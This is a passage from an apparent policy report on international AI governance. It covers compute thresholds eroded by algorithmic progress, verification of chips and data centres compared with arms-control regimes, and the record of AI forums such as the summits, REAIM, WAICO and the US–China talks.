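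Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training a model of the same capability takes about 9,600 chips after one year and 3,200 after two. By then the run uses about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, far below the limit, even though nobody has broken the agreement or changed its text.

How fast algorithms improve is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The range was five to 14 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the factor was about four.

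| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips after one year | Chips after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 16,000 | 8,900 |
| 3 times | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| 4 times | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| 5.3 times | 5,500 | 1,000 |

*Each row starts from 29,000 chips and assumes the same type of chip and a run of 100 days.*

These estimates rest on data that end in 2023 or on one executive's judgement, so they are a rough guide to the gains of 2026. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement came from methods that help most at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than people had assumed. If so, the chip count would fall more slowly as the runs became smaller.

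The drafters could lower the limit every year to keep up, but at a threefold yearly gain they would be regulating runs on about 120 chips after five years, a number within reach of many universities. They would also face pressure to raise the limit, because developers at the frontier have doubled their training compute roughly every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold tenfold for this reason. A single threshold cannot serve for long both to oversee the few largest developers, which favors raising it, and to keep a particular dangerous capability out of circulation, which favors lowering it.

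Compute also differs from uranium because a chip's operations leave nothing behind to count, whereas an inspector can weigh uranium years after a plant has enriched it. In this respect compute is more like the electricity that an enrichment plant uses. Modern centrifuges need only a small fraction of the electricity that earlier plants did, but the nuclear regime survived the change because it measures the enriched uranium. A training run produces a file whose size is a poor indicator of what the model can do, so inspectors must instead count the chips or find a trustworthy record of what the chips did.

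### Why one weapons ban has inspectors and another does not

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each ban a class of weapons, but only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate. Its members must declare, for example, any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and which is now used to make plastics. Inspectors can visit the larger producers. They also watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, which totalled more than 70,000 tonnes. The last of these were destroyed in July 2023.

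The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no means of inspection. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a large weapons programme for years. In the 1990s negotiators drafted a protocol that would have added visits to laboratories and factories, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined violator and would expose commercial secrets and research on defence against biological weapons.

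Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical weapons, partly for physical reasons. A militarily useful chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, along with factories and munitions. Microbes reproduce, so a small sample can become a large quantity, and the equipment used to grow them is also used to make vaccines. An inspector who counts the samples in a laboratory's freezer learns little about what the laboratory could produce next month.

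Training a frontier model resembles the chemical case, because it takes a large building, thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Once trained, the model resembles the biological case, because it is easy to copy and the computers that run it also do ordinary work. Inspections would therefore be most useful before a model is finished, and would do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

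The American objections of 2001 would be stronger if applied to AI. A visitor to a vaccine plant might notice a valuable process, but an inspector with full access to an AI company's computers could copy the model, which is the company's main product. Any workable inspection must therefore establish what a developer did without revealing the model, and few weapons inspections have had to protect so much information.

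### What inspectors could check today

An agreement on AI can apply to chips, which is the best reply to people who say that nobody can verify such an agreement. They usually have the finished model in mind. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres, according to Ansari. A state that wants to know whether a rival is preparing a frontier training run can look for these chips and for the power they draw.

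Ansari reviewed 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on compute and rated how close each was to use in April 2026. The table regroups some of the results by what an agreement might cover.

| Subject of the agreement | What inspectors could use now | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Who has advanced chips | Trade records, visits to factories and storage sites | A registry that follows each chip; signals that confirm its location |
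| Large data centres | Site visits, heat images, power use | Telling AI training from other heavy computing by power use |
| Operations used in training | Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Meters on the chip that resist tampering |
| How a developer trained a model | Direct access to code and data | Proof that keeps the model secret |

Location checks are among the more promising methods. A trusted server sends a coded request to a chip and times the response. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The network would help show whether chips had left the country that bought them, but not what the chips were being used for.

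Power use is a rougher indicator. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the run on 29,000 chips needs about 40 megawatts. The equally capable run two years later, on 3,200 chips, needs about 4.5 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres use. Power use also does not distinguish AI from weather forecasting or other scientific computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms.

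Software that analyses a data centre's activity can do better when the operator cooperates. In one test, it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But if training is rare, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 large jobs are AI training, and that the software misclassifies 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so inspectors would need a second method to sort them. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who is trying to deceive it.

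The largest gap is in verifying what happens inside the chips. A treaty limit of 10^26 operations needs a count that the other side can trust, but current counters are tools for engineers, and a determined state could tamper with them. Some chips contain a protected area that can sign a statement about the program it is running, which could let a developer prove that it had followed a rule without handing over the model. On Nvidia's H100, this feature did not work across the many chips that a frontier run requires, though Nvidia had suggested that a later generation would support this.

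Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Good enough meters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. On that estimate, work that began in 2026 would produce a usable system between about 2031 and 2034. By then more countries may be making advanced chips, and each new producer makes a registry harder to maintain.

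Baker, Kulp and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They described six largely independent approaches to checking large-scale AI work. Some use features built into chips, some use separate monitoring devices that inspectors attach to existing chips, and others rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. The separate devices could be used without waiting for a new generation of chips. To cheat, a state would have to defeat several methods together. They also said that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies, so they differ from Ansari mainly over what might become possible.

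Agreements do not need perfect checks. Ansari suggests that the standard should be whether inspectors would notice tampering, even if they could not prevent it, which is how the IAEA uses its seals and cameras. This standard is reasonable for rules on large sites. It offers less protection against training spread over several locations, which is becoming more practical, and almost none against misuse of an existing model.

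States could already verify some commitments on AI. They could check declarations of the largest data centres and the chips in them, provided that the host countries let inspectors in. Without the developer's own records, they could not yet confirm that every training run there had stayed below a limit. Establishing whether a model somewhere has a prohibited capability is harder still, and more efficient algorithms will add to the difficulty.

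### Responding to a violation

The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme shows how slowly a breach can reach the Security Council. The IAEA had been investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites since 2018. On 12 June 2025 its 35-member board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined soon afterwards. The IAEA's statute says that the board "shall report" such a breach to the Security Council. The board put this off three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), and acted on 9 September 2026.

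The IAEA's board can decide by vote, so procedure was not the obstacle there. Its resolution on Iran passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China voted against it, and since both also have vetoes in the Security Council, nobody expected the Council to take strong measures. The board's previous referral, in 2006, had led to sanctions under the same voting rules, when Russia and China were willing to support them.

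IAEA inspectors visited Iran's power plant at Bushehr in September 2026 but have not returned to the bombed enrichment sites. In November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). On November 19th the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Cameras, seals and decades of experience are of little use when a government refuses entry, and better chips would not solve that problem for AI.

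The attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities may also make other governments less willing to declare sensitive sites. Iran argues that two nuclear-armed states bombed facilities that were under international inspection. A government asked to give inspectors the locations of its most important data centres might worry that it was giving a rival a list of targets. The largest centres are hard to hide, so this concern would matter more for smaller or military ones.

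AI capabilities change within months, so fifteen months between a finding and a referral would be a very long time. The Security Council also could not reliably undo the violation. Iran could in principle hand over its uranium for inspectors to weigh, but a developer could delete a prohibited model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere.

The Council could do even less about a violation by one of the two leading AI powers. Powerful states have usually responded to each other's violations by leaving the agreement. The United States did this in 2019, when it withdrew from a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of a violation. The threat of withdrawal deters cheating only if the injured side can catch up in time. A government that believed a short lead in AI might be decisive would have less reason to fear the other side's withdrawal.

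Suppliers have a quicker remedy that works against private groups and states that depend on imported technology. They can refuse to sell more chips or close cloud accounts without asking the Security Council. These measures would not restrain the United States, which supplies much of the technology, and they give suppliers a power over their customers that many governments distrust.

### The condition of the older regimes

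The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, who review it about every five years and adopt conclusions by consensus. The latest review, which lasted four weeks and ended in New York on 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to fail to produce an agreed document. The parties last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

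The immediate cause of the deadlock at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, objecting that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the text forward, so no state had to block it formally (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). He then sought agreement on a procedural text about improving future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

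By then the text had shrunk from 13 pages to eight, and the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises had worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament, even while criticising one another in public. The previous failures had different causes. In 2015 the United States objected to plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it was occupying. None of these disputes concerned a technology that states did not know how to measure.

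New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Inspectors knew how to count missiles and warheads under the treaty, so its end suggests that good verification can't be relied on to preserve an agreement once the parties no longer want it.

The decline is only partial. The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, and its parties plan to review it next in 2031. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, although it checked only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found strain in the export control groups in 2025 but no serious effort to dismantle them. In October 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 150 to seven, with 25 abstentions, to approve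 Japan's yearly resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons (Jiji Press, 2026). China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

Like Wassenaar, the Australia Group decides by consensus, but it covers chemical and biological goods and Russia is not a member, as it is of Wassenaar. In their latest round of changes, the Australia Group's members agreed to tighten the control on DNA synthesis machines. It used to cover machines able to make chains longer than 1,500 units and now applies from 500. DNA synthesis, like AI chips, is a fast-moving technology with many civilian uses. The comparison is rough because the two groups cover different subjects, but it suggests that Wassenaar's trouble with chips owes more to its membership than to the difficulty of writing a control list entry for them.

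## The record of forums created for AI

Since 2023 governments have founded several forums solely for AI, and most of them do not require consensus. At the AI summits and at REAIM, the summits on military AI, the host drafts a statement, negotiates it with the governments it has invited, and then lets each one sign or decline. A single government cannot block the text the way Russia can in the CCW. These forums nearly always produce a text, but the texts vary in who signs them, how much the signatories commit to, and whether they follow through. Few of the forums track follow-through, so it is hard to establish.

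### The AI summits

The United Kingdom held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It chose a narrow subject, severe risks from frontier AI, and invited China despite objections at home. The 28 countries represented and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Each later host chose a broader subject.

| Summit | Main subject | Governments behind the final text | Who declined | What companies promised |
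|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Nobody | To let governments test models before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | China | To publish the level of risk at which they would stop |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment and AI in the public interest | About 60, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom | Nothing comparable, but the Seoul promises fell due |
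| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, access and investment | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No major AI power | To share data on how people use AI and test it in more languages |

The series has no charter, permanent staff or fixed membership, so the host has great influence. Britain called its event the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. In New Delhi two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, announced plans worth about $200 billion between them.

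The two governments that declined to sign in Paris seem to have had nearly opposite complaints. Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which relied on voluntary cooperation and did not limit what developers may build. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so his government evidently did not consider the declaration a form of it.

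Chatham House attributes the change of subject to countries' dependence on foreign AI. Most developing countries have no frontier AI of their own and rely on American or Chinese technology, so many of them care more about obtaining AI than about regulating it. Middle powers also worry about losing access, so they have become less willing to support strict rules. As the summits grew from 28 countries to nearly 90, governments with these priorities became the majority. The change of government in Washington made the shift larger, but India would probably have put development first anyway.

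Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It will not receive a list of unfinished commitments, because no official is responsible for following up at each summit on the promises made at the previous one.

### Which summit promises were kept

The Bletchley promise on testing was slow to take effect. Politico reported in April 2024 that the British government's AI Safety Institute still lacked access to most leading models before their release. Later that year the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The American institute had signed agreements with both companies in 2024, and in May 2026 it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most of the leading American developers have now agreed to some testing, although each can withdraw.

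In Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These were the most demanding promises of the series, and the deadline for publishing the frameworks meant outsiders could see which companies had met it.

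By March 2025, a month after the deadline, the research group METR counted 12 companies with published policies. About 20 companies had signed up by then. None of the 12 was Chinese, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had been among the first to sign. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline and completed it in August.

It is easier to check whether a company has published a safety policy than whether it follows it. Each company sets its own thresholds, measures its own models and can rewrite its policy. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and no body had the authority to decide who was right.

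At least one government, Britain's, kept the promise to fund the institutes, committing £100 million over two years. Chatham House describes this as a significant investment, but less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. At the Paris summit, governments and companies mostly announced investments, which are harder to assess because many run for years and some would have happened without a summit.

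### The safety institutes and the Safety Report

The first two institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024 the institutes of nine countries and the EU formed an international network, without China. The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now describes its work as measurement and evaluation.

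Who does the testing matters more than the new names. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, while the standards agency that houses CAISI is only consulted. The order also does not specify what officials should test for, and it expressly rules out any licence or permit. It is unclear how the arrangement will relate to CAISI's existing agreements with developers.

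The other lasting product of Bletchley is the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It is older than the UN Panel, and Yoshua Bengio leads both. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Representatives from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy democracies) sat on its advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

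The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second. It may have disliked the emphasis on risk, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects generally, but it can't have been reacting to policy advice, since the report does not recommend particular policies. In practice the loss is mostly political. Researchers at American companies and universities still supply much of the evidence, but an American official can now dismiss the findings without contradicting an earlier endorsement. The United States endorsed the declaration in New Delhi about two weeks after the report appeared.

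### REAIM and the cost of being specific

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) outside the UN. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. More than 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not.

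The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the joint pledge on AI warfare. That is 41%, somewhat more than the "third" in press accounts. The signatories included Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not sign.

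The A Coruña declaration contains 20 principles. Signatories affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and that armed forces need clear chains of command. They also support risk assessments, rigorous testing and training for operators. Governments are to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to share. Hiebert recounts in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that an expert commission attached to REAIM had asked for more in 2025, including a rule that AI must never be able to authorise a nuclear strike.

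Delegates gave several reasons for not signing. Some cited poor relations between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where those relations were heading. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament research institute, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is better off refusing restraint whatever the other does, although both would gain if both accepted it.

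The dilemma explains why states avoid limits that would put them at a disadvantage better than it explains why some governments refused the principles at A Coruña. An army that tests its systems and knows who is in command gives up very little to a rival. Refusing would have made more sense if governments feared that the principles would later become law, or that allies and courts would hold them to the text. The US refusal also fits its vote against the UN resolution on military AI three months earlier.

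REAIM does not require signatories to report on their actions, so it is unclear how many of the states that signed in 2024 changed their military rules. In the United States, one of those signatories, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy in January 2026 for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the use of AI by American forces. Under the strategy, they would use AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

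### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Unlike the summits, it has a treaty and a secretariat. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. According to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), the 29 original signatories included Russia, Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

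More countries signed over the following weeks, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 12 August China's foreign minister was citing 38 founders. None of them belongs to the G7 or the EU. Seven of the 11 members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, have signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not.

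*Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an article in the newspaper Kommersant by Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist who advises on BRICS, gives the fullest account of the agreement. Every member has one vote in the governing council, which seeks consensus and, if it fails, decides by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 founders took part, 26 votes would carry a decision and 13 could block it, so neither China nor Russia has a veto. On paper, this procedure is better than that of the CCW or Wassenaar.

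WAICO's members have less to fear from being outvoted, however, because the agreement covers only civilian AI and leaves disputes to consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. Sytnik's summary of the agreement includes no duty to limit a model, report on it or admit an inspector. WAICO is meant to coordinate standards, train specialists and run joint projects, and a government that loses a vote on one of these risks little more than its share of the budget.

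China will probably influence WAICO through the work done before a vote. It hosts the organization's headquarters and keeps the official copy of the treaty. Members must consider regional balance when they choose the council's chair and staff the secretariat, but they need not rotate the posts in a fixed order. WAICO has no permanent scientific body, although it intends to help align technical standards. If the secretariat drafts the proposals and China supplies much of the expertise, members could vote freely and still be choosing among Chinese options.

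The funding rules allow similar influence. Members pay annual contributions, and the council may also accept income from joint projects and voluntary funds from states, companies and individuals. The agreement does not limit the share that one donor can provide or require a public register of gifts, whereas gifts to the UN Panel must be public. A member can leave with at least one year's notice but must settle what it owes, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. He warns that without substantial growth, WAICO's future would be uncertain and some members might consider withdrawing.

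Ratification has only begun. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China's foreign ministry said in November that China had been the first to ratify. The Russian government has accepted the agreement by a decree effective 26 November 2026, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The article also gives that date as the start of the agreement itself, which may be a mix-up with the decree. Sytnik wrote in the autumn that many founders had yet to complete the procedure.

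WAICO has nonetheless started to meet. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran proposed a department for AI ethics at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing. An Iranian official also condemned the American and Israeli use of AI in the war against Iran. Military AI was therefore discussed even though WAICO's remit excludes it, but the exclusion prevents WAICO from acting on it.

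Supporters argue that WAICO gives a voice to countries that other forums leave out. Xi Jinping presented it as China's answer to the call of the global South. Guterres attended the signing and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Sytnik argues that the UN can help 193 states agree on principles but does not provide chips, cloud capacity or rights to use models, which WAICO might help its members obtain.

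Sceptics mostly doubt that WAICO will be independent of China. Sytnik asks whether it will spread technological capacity or only widen Chinese influence, and whether China might use it to bargain with the United States. Researchers at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, judged China's bid to lead AI governance more aspirational than effective so far, but thought it would be a mistake to dismiss it. One of them, Veronika Blablová, questioned the common view that WAICO is meant to set norms, since China talks at least as much about development and access. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* likewise argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority.

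On this view, WAICO should be judged by whether its members gain computing power, skills and a share in writing standards that they could not have got from China directly, rather than by its lack of binding rules. Its first months provide no evidence either way.

### The G7 scheme and the Council of Europe convention

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima Process. The OECD added a reporting scheme in February 2025. Companies fill in a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

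The scheme lets readers compare companies' answers to the same questions, which neither the summits nor REAIM made possible. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and companies can ignore the questionnaire. Political support may also be fading. The organisers updated the scheme in May 2026, but G7 leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted at Évian in June, according to Tanner and colleagues. The leaders did invite the heads of several AI companies to a working lunch, and one of their nine declarations, on protecting minors online, included commitments on chatbots and on AI-generated images of child abuse.

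The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first legally binding treaty on AI on 17 May 2024. Parties must make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. The United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members helped negotiate the treaty, and the Biden administration signed it that September.

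The negotiators won this wider support by allowing exceptions. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can apply the same obligations or address the risks by other means, so each government decides how far the convention applies to frontier developers. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

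The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Progress has been slow even among its sponsors. More than a year after the text was adopted, the EU was still considering whether to conclude the convention, as proposed in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Each party must report to the others within two years of joining and periodically after that. This is more follow-up than any of the summits require, but each government writes its own report.

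### The talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

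*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts that the two sides published. The American text refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. The White House expected the next exchange by November, and China expected it in November. Neither text defines an incident, so it is unclear whether a government would have to report a cyberattack by an AI agent, the theft of a model or a failed safety test.

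On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of evaluating advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help both countries without slowing either, because a better test for dangerous capabilities doesn't oblige a government to act on the result.

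Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. This second rule would allow drones to pick their own targets once a commander had ordered an offensive, but the first would not.

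The Chinese account also differed. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but that passage does not mention military decisions. The White House had not yet released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. Neither CNA nor AsiaOne mentions a separate session of the new dialogue. The November agreement may therefore be broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is known mainly from one minister's description.

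It also seems inconsistent with what the two governments did elsewhere. Neither had signed the A Coruña declaration, and the United States had just asked in Geneva for a non-binding result on autonomous weapons. The United States seems more willing to accept a principle of human involvement in a conversation with one rival than in a text that other states could cite against it.

The talks could easily stall. On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened controls on chips that Chinese companies use through data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the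 chance of safety talks, because Beijing no longer knew whom to talk to in Washington. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The incident channel may prove the more useful half of the agreement. Chatham House thinks durable governance of AI may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than coordinating. In such a crisis, two governments with a working channel could at least find out whether an attack by an AI system was deliberate.

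### Whether smaller forums do better

American officials prefer to work in like-minded groups. The usual argument for such groups is that a few governments with similar interests can agree faster and on more. The record of the forums created for AI offers some support for this. The Seoul promises came from 16 companies, and the only binding treaty on AI and human rights came from a regional body, while the New Delhi declaration had nearly 90 supporters but committed them to very little.

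But a forum can be small because its text is demanding. REAIM is the clearest example, because its subject and organisers stayed much the same while its text became more specific. The number of signatures fell from over 60 to 35, and the strongest military powers were among those that did not sign. The 2026 text therefore does not show that 35 states can agree on more than 60 states can, because the text itself drove the others away. The change of government in Washington explains some of the drop, so the wording alone probably accounts for less than all of it.

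The smallest forum, between the United States and China, has published the least. The two countries do not need to satisfy 126 other states, as they do in the CCW, yet they have no public agreed text on military AI. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Negotiating with fewer states does not solve either problem.

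Smaller forums have not been better at checking what governments do either. No forum described here sends inspectors to see what a government is doing with AI. The closest equivalent is the safety institutes' testing of models, which depends on agreements between one government and one company. Participants in the Brookings discussion generally thought independent evaluation also needed to develop beyond these institutes. The chemical weapons inspectorate has far greater reach, and it serves a nearly universal treaty with 193 members.

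Selective forums still have the practical advantage that they can start without the states that refuse to join. The safety institutes, the OECD questionnaire and the A Coruña principles all exist because their participants did not have to wait for every state to agree. They have produced methods and information that a wider agreement could use later, but so far they have limited only willing governments and companies.

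| Forum | Who belongs | How it decides | What it produced | What members did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites; 28 countries at first, nearly 90 by 2026 | Each government signs or declines | Declarations, company promises, safety institutes, the Safety Report | Institutes test some models; 12 companies had published safety policies by March 2025; the United States stopped backing the report |
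| REAIM | 85 states attended in 2026 | Each government signs or declines | Three non-binding texts, the last with 20 principles | No reporting; the United States and China declined the 2026 text |
| WAICO | 38 founding states, none from the G7 or EU | Consensus, then two-thirds, with one vote each | A founding treaty for civilian AI | China has ratified and Russia has accepted; a first summit took place in Beijing |
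| G7 and OECD scheme | Seven governments; companies that volunteer | Agreement among the governments | A code of conduct and a public questionnaire | About 20 organisations reported in the first round; nobody audits the answers |
| Council of Europe convention | 46 member states and others that join | Ministers adopted the text; each state ratifies | A binding treaty with exceptions for defence and security | Slow ratification; parties must report once bound |
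| US–China talks | Two states | Both must agree | A dialogue, an incident channel and an oral understanding on military AI | The leaders met in November, and their governments described the result differently |

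## Proposals for an international AI agency

None of the forums created for AI can inspect a developer's data centre or stop a training run. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and officials have proposed founding an agency that could, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Other proposals would give the agency much less power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos that found seven institutional models in the literature. A simpler way to sort the proposals is by the agency's main task: to assess evidence, set standards, inspect and license developers, or build AI jointly.

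### What the agency would do

An agency that only assesses evidence requires the least of governments. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues proposed one for digital technology in 2023, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The climate panel reviews published research but cannot order countries to cut emissions. The UN's Panel on AI already does similar work assessing evidence about AI.

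Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a standard-setting body, the International AI Organisation, in the same year. They based it partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee their airlines. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this body would certify whole jurisdictions, whereas a nuclear-style agency monitors individual firms and facilities. Each government would answer for the developers on its territory, so the organisation would need few inspectors and see few trade secrets. Trager and colleagues suggested that certified countries could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries.

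The most expensive task proposed for an international agency is building frontier AI jointly. Many such proposals copy CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project, absorb the companies' separate efforts and train frontier models at heavily guarded sites. By 2030 one such site might need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield argues that a shared project would be safer and less adversarial than a race between companies or states. But the plan leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase, and until then China would have good reason to see the partnership as a rival.

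### An agency that inspects data centres

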